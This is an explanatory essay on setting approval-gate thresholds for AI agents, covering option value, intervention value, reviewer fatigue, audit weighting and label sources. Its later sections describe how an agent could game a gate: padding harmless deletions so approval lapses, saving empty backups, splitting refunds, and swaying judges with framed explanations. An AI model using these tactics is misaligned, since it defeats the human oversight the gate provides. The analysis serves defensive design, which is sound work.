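Suppose a manager asks the support agent to delete 12,000 inactive customers' records, and this shop can't restore deleted records. Deleting them saves $100 in storage fees. There is a 2% chance that a supplier will recall a product these customers bought. If it does, not having their addresses would cost the shop $4,000. The supplier will announce its decision by Monday, and waiting until then costs $10.

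- **Delete now:** $100 − 0.02 × $4,000 = $20. The deletion looks worthwhile.
- **Wait, then decide:** 0.98 × $100 − $10 = $88. The shop deletes the records only if there is no recall.
- **Wait, but learn nothing:** $20 − $10 = $10. The delay was a waste.

The possibility of learning raises the value of waiting from $10 to $88, so the quasi-option value is $78. The shop gains only $68 from the announcement, because without it the shop would have deleted the records at once and got $20. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) draws this distinction between quasi-option value and the value of information to the decision as a whole.

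If the shop had a bin, it could delete the records today and restore them on Monday if necessary. It would have no reason to wait, even though the chance of a recall would be the same. So two actions with equal expected losses can deserve different treatment.

For the gate, the benefit of a pause is then prL + v, where v is the value of anything else the shop learns before the action runs. Asking is worthwhile when prL + v > c. The harness can often get v by delaying the action without asking anyone. For example, holding a mass email for ten minutes gives a manager who notices a wrong price time to cancel it, and takes nobody's attention if nothing is wrong.

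The argument doesn't justify delay in every case. If no new information is coming, v is zero. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. If the agent needs approval to freeze an account that a thief is emptying, each minute of review may cost the shop money it can't get back.

### The risk of continuing and the value of intervening

The formula has also used one r for every call, but reviewers spot some mistakes much more easily than others. Suppose two calls each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. In the first, the mistake would appear in the approval request as the wrong customer's name, and the reviewer would catch it half the time. In the second, it would be in a string of digits that the reviewer can't check, and they would catch it one time in 100. Asking saves $50 on average in the first case and $1 in the second. If asking costs $2, the gate should send only the first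 call to the reviewer. A threshold on the chance of harm can't separate the two calls, because that chance is the same for both.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters. They distinguished two quantities at any point in an agent's run:

- risk of continuing = P(the run ends badly if the agent carries on)
- value of intervening = E[outcome if someone intervenes] − E[outcome if the agent carries on]

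In the approval case, the first is only p, and the second is prL − c. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also treats the effect of intervening as the quantity a controller needs.

Ordinary logs aren't enough to measure the value of intervening, because they record only what happened after the choice that was made. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore used a simulated environment that they could replay exactly. They replayed runs up to a chosen point, checking that each step matched the original, and then tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner, and quitting. A success scored 1 and a failure −1, with small deductions for a handoff and for each further step, and quitting scored 0. This gave them the outcome of all three choices at each point, which they used only to train and evaluate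 the controller. The finished controller picked an option based on the run so far.

Their main test used ALFWorld and two agents built on small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured regret, the score of the best option minus the score of the option the controller chose, averaged over the test points. To isolate the effect of the training target, they changed only what the statistical model learned to predict and kept the same 26 input features, model type and method of setting thresholds.

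| What the model learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| The score if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| The score with intervention minus the score without | 0.152 |
| Whether the intervention would succeed | 0.124 |
| The score with intervention | 0.094 |

Changing the target from failure to the score with intervention cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. On a second set of test points, mostly from the middle of runs, regret fell similarly, from 0.295 to 0.098. Using the difference between the scores with and without intervention did worse than using only the score with intervention, probably because the controller has a third option, quitting. A difference of zero could mean that both the agent and the expert would succeed or that both would fail, and the controller should quit only in the second case. Giving the controller predictions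 of both scores reduced regret in the main test to 0.069.

### Why recalibration can't repair the wrong target

A developer can recalibrate a poor risk score to match how often calls are actually harmful. If calls scored at 30% are harmful only 1% of the time, the developer relabels 30% as 1%. The usual methods apply an increasing function, so a call that scored higher than another still scores at least as high afterwards. If the function is strictly increasing, every threshold on the new scale stops the same calls as some threshold on the old one. Two calls that had the same score also still have the same score, even if a reviewer could catch the mistake in only one of them.

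In ALFWorld, intervening was the best choice at 46% of the points with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%. These two kinds of points were mixed together across the whole range of scores. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also recalibrated a score based on the agent's stated confidence. This cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, which is nearly perfect, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

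Calibration is still necessary if the developer compares the score directly with c/(rL), because an event scored at 1 in 850 has to happen in about 1 in 850 such cases. Calibration corrects only the score, so the developer also has to estimate r for each kind of call.

Risk alone is enough to decide when to ask a person in one case, where the intervention always succeeds and always imposes the same burden. Only the chance of failure then varies, so the optimal rule is to intervene when that chance exceeds a threshold. The standard approval gate, which applies one threshold to one risk score, comes close to assuming such a reviewer. That assumption gets worse as the reviewer becomes less reliable and as their reliability varies more between kinds of call.

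### The online test and its limits

The branching results came from single decisions with an expert planner available. Zhang, Wan and colleagues then froze their controllers and ran them on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where each decision affected what came next. The controller could hand a task to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to finish.

| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
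| Never intervene | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% |
| Hand off or quit based on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Hand off or quit based on predicted outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% |

The controller trained on the outcomes of interventions asked for help less often and completed more tasks. It scored higher in all six runs, by an average of 0.166. But its average score was only 0.020, barely better than the −0.010 for quitting every task at the first decision. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to quit.

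The size of the effect depends on the intervention. Regret fell by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, but by 0.03 or less on two sets of reasoning questions, where the agent only checked its own answer. When the researchers let the ALFWorld expert take only two or three steps, the single predictions about interventions did worse on average than the failure score. Only the controller that used predictions of both outcomes still did better than the failure score.

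The most important difference between this set-up and an approval gate is the kind of help the agent gets. Here, an expert or a stronger model took over the task and never got tired. A person at an approval prompt says yes or no, often with little context, and then the agent carries on. That person may be closer to the weakened expert than to the full one. The agents also ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those that companies now trust with payments and production systems. Their tasks were simulated household chores, where most failures damage nothing, so a failure is not equivalent to a harmful action.

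The case for training on the effect of the intervention doesn't depend on those details, because it follows from comparing asking with not asking. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, similarly recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. The size of the gain and the way of getting the data may not carry over. Researchers can rewind a simulated kitchen and try the other option, but a shop that has sent a refund can't go back and see whether its manager would have refused it.

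## What data could a threshold be learned from?

The harness records past tool calls automatically, but it doesn't label them as dangerous or harmless. To get those labels, the shop could use its staff's past approval decisions, see which calls caused harm, pay experts to judge the calls, or write test cases whose answers it already knows. Approval decisions take almost no extra work to collect, because staff make one each time they answer a prompt.

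### What people approve

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) advises developers to learn approval tiers from users' behaviour and to stop asking about actions that a user always approves, such as web searches. But users approve almost everything. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, but many of those plans were presumably just not what the user wanted, so a rejection doesn't mark a plan as dangerous.

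People also change how they review over time. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. They approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the number of comments they made on the code fell by 22% and the number of words in them by 28%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same repositories, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved, so the rise in approvals could reflect better code or lower standards. A threshold fitted to these approvals could not be used to tell which.

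Even a careful reviewer may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

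Approvals also depend on the circumstances. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. Trust and time pressure affected how closely they looked. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, and to record whether a user who refuses is rejecting one action or the whole approach.

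### The study of 1,053 testers

The best evidence on how often people catch a dangerous command is still the experiment with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published when it made its automated judge the default. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

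The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Judge blocked it | Judge allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the judge. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped only six more commands than the judge alone.

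Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The judge's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers could be due to fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between people, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, and may have been careless from the start. The announcement doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous prompt.

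The testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the testers' harmless commands the judge would have stopped. The dangerous commands were obvious, and real ones are often harder to spot. But even if real owners refused three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

### What a gate learns from approvals

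Suppose people review all 10,000 of the support agent's weekly calls, 50 of them dangerous as before. They approve 97% of the calls overall and refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones. (These two rates come from different groups of people, so the result is only an illustration.)

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **50 dangerous calls** | 43 | 7 |
| **9,950 harmless calls** | 9,657 | 293 |

A gate that copied these decisions perfectly would let through 43 of the 50 dangerous calls, a false negative rate of 86%. It would also stop 300 calls, 293 of them harmless. A gate that approved everything would agree with the reviewers 97% of the time, so agreement with users is a poor test of a gate.

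A single approval is also very weak evidence that a call is safe. Before review, 1 in 200 calls was dangerous, and among the approved calls about 1 in 225 was.

Collecting more approvals of the same kind may not help much. An agent's most frequent requests make up most of what a tired reviewer sees, so a record of constant approval partly reflects how often the agent asks. When users click "always allow", the permission also stays in force after that request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do.

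Software can predict people's permission decisions fairly well. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people trained an imaginary personal assistant by choosing, for each piece of data a tool requested, whether to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. A model that combined each person's past choices with those of similar people predicted that person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 94.4% when the model made only high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% when it had no history for the person.

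These figures measure how well the model predicts what people will allow, which isn't always what they should allow. Some requests were for data the tool didn't need. Participants agreed to share this data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the tool needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly thought it didn't. The study also covered only the sharing of personal data in made-up scenarios, which differs considerably from running commands or sending money.

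Salerno and colleagues describe a more recent system, Hedwig, by Shukla and colleagues. It learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback, and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. Feedback is more informative than a click to approve or refuse because it can include a reason. The gate can use "Don't touch the payments folder" to help assess the next action, but it may not be able to use a refusal alone that way.

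Approvals are therefore a reasonable guide to which interruptions annoy people. A shop could use them to decide how to word a prompt or when to show it. It could also use them to stop asking about actions it already knows are harmless, but not to find out which actions are harmless.

### Waiting to see what goes wrong

The gate exists to prevent harm, so observed harm looks like a better label, but the shop sees a call's outcome only if the call runs. When the gate blocks a $900 refund to a new card, the shop may never learn whether the request came from a thief or a customer who had lost her old card.

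Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this as the selective labels problem in 2017, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no outcomes for the people the judge detained. Their solution uses differences between judges, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have held. A shop could compare strict and lenient managers this way if it assigned requests to them at random. It would still have no outcomes for actions that every manager refuses.

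The missing outcomes can mislead the shop even about calls that did run. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 bulk emails, and 100 contain a serious error. A good reviewer refuses 80 of those 100 and approves everything else. The shop sends 920 emails, 20 of them with errors, so its records show a failure rate of 2.2%. If the shop stops reviewing the agent's emails because that rate is low, the failure rate will rise to 10%.

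In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe their own product, a gate that stops asking about a type of action after enough clean approvals. They point out that a clean record may be evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent, and say they know of no way to solve this problem using the approval records alone.

Unnoticed harm is another problem, because it gets recorded as success. The shop's owner will know within minutes if the agent deletes a live database, but may never find out if it emails the customer list to a stranger. A customer who receives someone else's refund may not report it. A gate fitted to these records would require approval more often for deletions than for actions that could leak data.

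If the shop notices only a quarter of the harm from some type of call, its estimate of p, the chance of harm, will be a quarter of the true value. With a break-even chance of 1 in 850, the gate wouldn't require approval until the true chance was about 1 in 210.

Investigators can find some of this hidden harm by reading old sessions. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The two grades separate damage the user requested from damage the agent caused on its own initiative. But this method can't find harm in sessions that were never flagged, and the grades come from another model and may be wrong.

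### Asking experts

An expert can label a call without waiting to see whether it causes harm, and can also label calls that were blocked. But experts may disagree about what is too risky.

Turan tested this by having a language model judge the 125 coding-agent actions from his fatigue simulation as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. One model playing three roles is a poor substitute for three experts, and Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so human experts might agree more on ordinary cases or less on all of them.

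Much of this disagreement was about how much risk to accept, and more labels won't settle that. The shop has to decide how bad a loss is compared with an interruption. It should therefore ask its experts narrower questions, such as whether the action matches the request, whether anyone can undo it, and who would be affected if it were wrong.

Taneja and Weber similarly checked 50 randomly chosen actions that their gate had held for review. They found that the gate had put 49 of the commands in the right category, such as reading a password file or deleting data. They were evaluating their own product, and they report no measure of agreement between independent reviewers. But a command's category is at least a matter of fact, which a second expert can check.

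### Writing the cases

A developer can also invent dangerous calls. These are easy to label, and the labels are mostly reliable, because the developer knows what each call is supposed to do. Invented calls can also cover disasters that haven't happened yet.

Anthropic tested its judge on 1,000 invented attempts to send sensitive data outside a company and only 52 real cases of overeager actions. The real set was small because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone to catch and label it. The judge missed 5.7% of the invented cases and 17% of the real ones. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap isn't due only to one set being invented. Still, a team shouldn't use a miss rate from invented attacks to predict how often an approval gate will miss an honest mistake.

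The mix of cases also affects the result. Taneja and Weber disguised dangerous commands in eight ways and tested whether their gate could detect them. It detected every command they had wrapped inside another command, but none they had split into separate download and run steps. The gate scored 75% when every case counted equally and 52% when every type of disguise did. The test contained more wrapped commands because they were easy to generate. A threshold fitted to such a set would also be biased towards the cases that were easiest to write.

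### How many dangerous examples are enough?

To claim with 95% confidence that its gate misses less than 1% of dangerous calls, the shop needs to test the gate on 299 dangerous calls with trustworthy labels, and the gate must stop them all. If the gate's true miss rate is m, the chance of it stopping n dangerous calls in a row is (1 − m)^n. With m at 1%, this chance first falls below 5% when n is 299. If the gate misses one call, the shop needs 473.

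Dangerous calls are rare, so the shop needs many calls to collect 299 dangerous ones. It needs about 60,000 if 1 call in 200 is dangerous, and about 3 million if 1 in 10,000 is. Someone also has to find the dangerous ones among them.

The same arithmetic applies to rules that waive approval after a run of clean approvals. Taneja and Weber calculated that ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ruling out 5% takes 59, and ruling out 2% takes 149. In their system any refusal resets the count, so if the true rate is 5%, reaching a run of 59 would take 392 requests on average. A person reviewing that many is likely to get tired, which makes the later approvals less informative. Their gate always requires approval for its most severe types of action, such as changing access rights, however clean the record.

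A miss rate of 17% on 52 examples means nine misses, and with so small a sample the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. The true rate could be about half the reported one or nearly twice as high. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any danger that nobody noticed. They are therefore not a random sample of dangerous actions, which the interval assumes.

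A developer can build this uncertainty into the choice of threshold. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Doomed from the Start* for a different purpose, to save computing costs by stopping agents that were going to fail their task. They wanted to limit how often they stopped a run that would have succeeded. For each candidate threshold, they counted how many successful runs would be allowed to finish and calculated the lowest completion rate consistent with that count at 95% confidence. They used the strictest threshold for which this rate still met their target.

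An approval gate is meant to catch dangerous calls. Suppose the shop has 100 of them and wants to miss no more than 10%.

| Threshold | Dangerous calls missed, out of 100 | Highest miss rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8.9% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 10.2% |

The shop should choose 0.3. At 0.4 the observed miss rate is only 5%, but 100 examples aren't enough to rule out a true rate above 10%. Of the thresholds that pass, 0.3 stops the fewest harmless calls.

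Ruan and colleagues set a threshold for each of the first six steps of a run by searching 46,656 combinations of settings. In a search that large, the best combination may have scored well partly by luck. They therefore freeze the chosen settings and test them once on runs not used in the search. If the result falls short of the target, the system stops nothing. An approval gate that fails such a test should instead go back to asking for approval on more calls.

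The bound holds for any scores, but it assumes that future cases are drawn independently from the same source as past ones. A hundred calls from three bad sessions contain much less information than a hundred from different sessions. Ruan and colleagues say that if the tasks change, the developer has to update the scores and thresholds with newly labelled data. An attacker can also break the assumption deliberately, for example by asking for $99 to stay under a $100 limit.

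### Random audits

The shop can fill some of the gaps in its records by having an expert carefully examine randomly chosen calls. It should audit more of the calls that the gate rates as suspicious, because dangerous ones are more common there. But it also has to audit some of the others to find the dangerous calls that the gate misses.

Some calls were more likely to be audited than others, so the shop then has to correct for this. It uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts each audited call as 1/π calls, where π was its chance of selection. A dangerous call that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 dangerous calls.

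Suppose the gate handles 10,000 calls in a week, and the expert audits 390.

| Group | Calls | Audited | Dangerous calls found | Each counts for | Estimated dangerous calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the gate | 200 | 50 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Allowed, score near the threshold | 800 | 160 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Allowed, low score | 9,000 | 180 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The audit found 13 dangerous calls, and the gate had allowed three of them, which suggests a miss rate of 23%. With the weights, the estimate is 60 missed out of 100, or 60%.

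This estimate is very uncertain because half of the total comes from one call. If the expert had happened to find nothing in the low-score group, the estimated miss rate would have been 20%. The shop has to combine several weeks of audits before it can rely on the result. The audits also take a lot of time, nearly 20 hours for 390 calls at three minutes each.

The weights work only if every call has some chance of being selected for audit and the shop knows what that chance was. The harness should make the draw after the agent has requested the call, so the agent can't behave differently when an audit is coming. The expert can judge a blocked deletion from the records, or the shop can run it on a copy of the database, but the shop shouldn't let it run on the real one just to see what happens.

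Reviewers need audits as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending them proposals that contain a serious error, with the action blocked from running, and recording whether they notice. This repeats Anthropic's experiment on a firm's own staff. The shop could use it to measure r, the chance that a reviewer refuses a harmful action, and could repeat it at different workloads to see how quickly r falls as workload rises.

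### Labels from people who haven't heard the agent's side

An auditor who reads the agent's explanation first may agree with it, and the agent would then have helped label its own action. For example, if the agent writes "deleting unused test volume", the auditor is likely to check whether deleting a test volume is reasonable instead of whether the volume is a test volume at all.

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated judge so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including those messages and the results of tool calls, the judge did worse on the company's overeagerness tests. Anthropic thinks this is partly because a longer record leaves more room for the agent's framing to influence the judge. Human auditors may well be open to the same influence.

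The auditor should see the user's request, the exact call, and the facts the harness looked up, such as which environment the volume belongs to. The shop should hide the gate's score and the original reviewer's decision until the auditor has answered. It can then show the agent's explanation and record whether the auditor changes their mind. If auditors often change their minds, either the explanations contain facts the harness should be collecting, or the agent is persuading people.

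### Why the threshold should stay frozen between updates

If the gate updates after every decision, the agent's requests become the gate's training data. Suppose a gate stops requiring approval for any type of action that reviewers approve at least 97% of the time. A support agent has asked to delete records 20 times, and reviewers refused four of those requests because they involved real customers. The approval rate is 80%, so the gate still requires approval for deletions.

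The agent then starts a task that creates temporary records, and asks to delete 180 of them. Reviewers rightly approve every request. They have now approved 196 of 200 deletions, or 98%, so the gate stops requiring approval for deletions. The next request to delete a real customer's record goes through without review, although nobody has ever approved one.

The agent didn't need to intend any of this, but an agent trying to loosen the gate could do the same thing on purpose by making harmless requests of the right type. It could also save its doubtful requests for the end of a long session, or avoid requests that people might refuse, so that the records contain no refusals.

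If the threshold were frozen, those 180 requests wouldn't change it until the next update. The shop would then fit a new threshold to the audited calls, test it on labelled calls not used for fitting, and list the past calls that the new threshold would allow but the old one would have stopped. A person reading that list would see the four refused deletions. The shop should keep the old threshold in case the new one is worse.

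Each update is also another chance to be wrong by luck. Taneja and Weber make a similar point about gates that decide separately for each type of action. At 95% confidence, an organization deciding on 100 separate permissions should expect to grant about five by mistake if every one is exactly at the limit of acceptable risk. Fewer updates, each based on more data, leave fewer chances for error.

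A frozen gate doesn't adjust to changes such as Railway's new recovery window. If a provider removed such a window, the shop would need to respond before the next scheduled update. It makes sense to let staff tighten the gate at any time and require the full review only before loosening it.

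## Which of the gate's inputs can the model influence?

Freezing the threshold stops the agent from shifting it between updates, but the agent still chooses the actions that the gate scores. A sceptic could argue from this that an approval is worth very little:

1. The gate decides only from its inputs.
2. The agent's choices affect those inputs.
3. The agent is more likely to finish its task if the gate lets its calls run.
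4. So the agent can gain by choosing whatever makes the inputs look safe.
5. So an approval shows that the agent found a request that looks safe, not that the action is safe.

By definition, a gate decides only from its inputs, since anything the harness looks up for it is also an input. The gate's approval usually helps the agent finish its task, but there are exceptions. The agent gains nothing by disguising a lookup that the gate always allows, and an agent that gets as much credit for asking a person as for finishing the task has no reason to avoid asking. The remaining steps of the argument are harder to judge, and the last one is wrong as a general rule.

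### From the agent's choice to the finished task

A causal influence diagram is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special symbols for an agent's decision and for its utility, meaning whatever the agent is built or trained to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to work out when an agent could gain by controlling some variable X. They imagined letting a decision change X while its other effects stayed as they were. If that could change the agent's expected utility, whichever optimal policy it followed, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. They proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains this path, possibly with other variables in between:

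decision → X → utility

One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system could gain by changing those opinions. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would earn nothing. The system would still have an incentive to influence the predicted clicks through its choice of posts, which is its intended task.

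For a gate, the path is:

choice of action → action metadata → verdict → task completed

When the support agent requests a $38 refund, its request sets the amount and the card number, the gate allows the call based on them, and the customer gets her money. The agent's choice affects the gate's decision, and therefore the outcome, through every piece of action metadata, because the metadata describes the action the agent chose. This is true even of facts the harness looks up independently. The harness may check whether a volume has a backup, but the agent chose which volume to delete.

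A gate therefore can't avoid the agent's influence. If its inputs were the same whatever the agent chose, it would have to give the same verdict on looking up an order and deleting the customer table. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) makes the general point that a rule for assessing people can't be gamed if nobody's behaviour can affect it, but such a rule also can't encourage anyone to behave better.

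The theorem is too weak to prove the sceptic's case. A diagram "allows" an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce one, so the incentive may be absent in a particular shop. Everitt and colleagues also note that diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger. The path in the diagram is the same whether the agent disguises a dangerous deletion or replaces it with a safe one.

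### Gaming and improvement

To tell those two apart, the diagram must also include the action's real risk as a variable. The agent's influence on the gate is acceptable as long as the gate's risk estimate falls only when the real risk falls.

Early work on how people adapt to automated decisions, such as *Strategic Classification* (2015), treated adaptation mainly as something to guard against. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the quality it is meant to predict, from improvement, which changes both. In its example, a company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without getting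 better at the job.

Backups create the same problem for an approval gate. Suppose the support agent asks to delete the customer table, the deletion has a 1 in 100 chance of being a mistake, and a mistake would cost $10,000. A good backup fails one time in 20, and restoring the data from it costs $200.

| What the agent does first | Does the gate see a backup? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | $100 |
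| Saves an empty file as the backup | Yes | $100 |
| Saves a copy on the volume it is about to delete | Yes | $100 |
| Saves a good copy on a separate system | Yes | About $7 |

If asking costs $2 and the reviewer catches 17% of mistakes, a question saves $17 on average when the expected loss is $100, so it is worth asking. With the good copy, it saves only about $1.20, so the gate should let the deletion run. The agent has influenced the gate's decision by making the deletion safer, which is what the shop wants. But a gate that checks only whether a backup exists would also skip the question when the backup is the empty file or the copy that the deletion destroys.

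Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when a rule can encourage the right kind of effort. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the test and homework scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If both scores count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

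If cheating and copying earn 5 points an hour instead, half an hour of each adds 2.5 points to both scores, which beats an hour of study on both. Then no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If the student can't replace studying with other effort that produces scores at least as good, some simple weighting of the scores will reward studying.

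A check that a backup exists gives the same result for an empty file, which takes a second to save, as for a good backup, which may take ten minutes. No threshold on that result will favour the good backup. The harness could instead restore the backup on a spare machine and count the records, so that saving an empty file wouldn't help the agent.

Even with a good measure, an agent may do only as much as the gate requires. Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always try to raise their scores, but an agent facing a threshold is more like those in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), which make enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. If the gate accepts a backup from the last seven days, the agent gains nothing by making a new one, even if the shop took 400 orders this morning.

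A gate's inputs don't all have to be causes of safety. Miller and colleagues showed this with an example of a rule that uses only a consequence of quality, which people can change directly to get a better score. People still improve if changing it together with a real cause of quality takes less effort than changing it alone. Similarly, a successful test restore doesn't make a backup good, but it is a useful input if making a good backup is the easiest way to pass the test.

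The developer still has to know what makes actions safer. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as discovering which variables cause which, and a threshold fitted to past records may get the causes wrong. Suppose refunds with a ticket number rarely went wrong in the past because staff opened a ticket only after checking the order. A risk score fitted to those records will be lower for refunds with a ticket number. If the agent learns to open a ticket for every refund, the scores will fall even though nobody has checked the orders.

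Adaptation can also expose such mistakes. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes using people's responses to a rule to find out which features actually affect the outcome. If every refund now has a ticket number and just as many go wrong, the shop learns that ticket numbers didn't make refunds safer. But it learns this only after issuing bad refunds, and only if it notices them.

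### How freely the agent can change each input

The inputs below run roughly from the easiest for the agent to change to the hardest.

| Input | Who produces it | How the agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's explanation | The agent | Write a different one |
| Its stated risk level | The agent | State a different level |
| Tool labels | The tool's author or the operator | Use another tool that has the same effect |
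| The form of the request | The agent, within the tool's limits | Divide, combine or reorder calls |
| The state of the environment | Anyone who acted earlier | Change it before making the request |
| Identity and credentials | The operator or a service provider | Use another credential within its reach |
| The user's own words | The user | Prompt the user to say something else |

The agent can change its explanation without changing its action. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning that web-browsing agents had given for their steps and left the steps and screenshots alone. Language models that judged the runs then mistook failures for successes up to 90% more often, and warning them not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. These models were grading finished tasks, not approving actions. Because researchers rewrote the reasoning, the experiment measures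 how easily an explanation can sway a judge, not how often agents try to do so. That risk is a reason to withhold the explanation from the gate, as Anthropic does.

A risk level stated by the agent is in effect a one-word explanation. OpenHands, a software kit for building coding agents, can add a risk field to every tool that isn't read-only, and the agent fills it in when it calls the tool. Under the default policy, the software asks a person only if the level is "high" or unknown. This can fail even if the agent is honest, since the PocketOS agent would probably have rated the deletion it carried out as low risk. OpenHands acknowledges in its documentation that the model can be manipulated, and offers additional checks that don't rely on the model's judgement.

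Agents don't normally write tool labels, but they choose which tools to use. A shop may have labelled its record-deletion tool as destructive and forgotten that its general database tool can also delete records. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) labels each tool by what it does instead of by its name, and gives a borderline tool the higher of two risk levels. It concedes that labelling tools individually doesn't account for the danger of combining tools that are harmless separately.

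Some parts of a request determine what the action does, so the agent can't misstate them without changing the action. If the agent enters $38 as the refund amount, the shop pays $38, so the agent can make the amount look smaller only by paying less. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use web browsers. Before an action that may be irreversible, the software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the page element that the agent is about to use, and ignores both the visible label and the model's summary. If a button labeled "Continue" sends the form to another company, the reviewer sees that company's address. The agent can still influence what the gate sees by splitting a $400 refund into five $80 refunds, each with an accurate amount.

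A value's origin is harder to establish than the value itself. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that untrusted text may determine which trusted value the agent selects. For example, a customer may have two cards on file, and a planted message may tell the agent to refund the older one, which a thief now holds. The card number comes from the shop's database, so a record of its source would show nothing wrong. The agent could also use the wrong card without any attack, because the shop's records may be out of date. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats every value the agent proposes as untrusted and checks it against what the user asked for.

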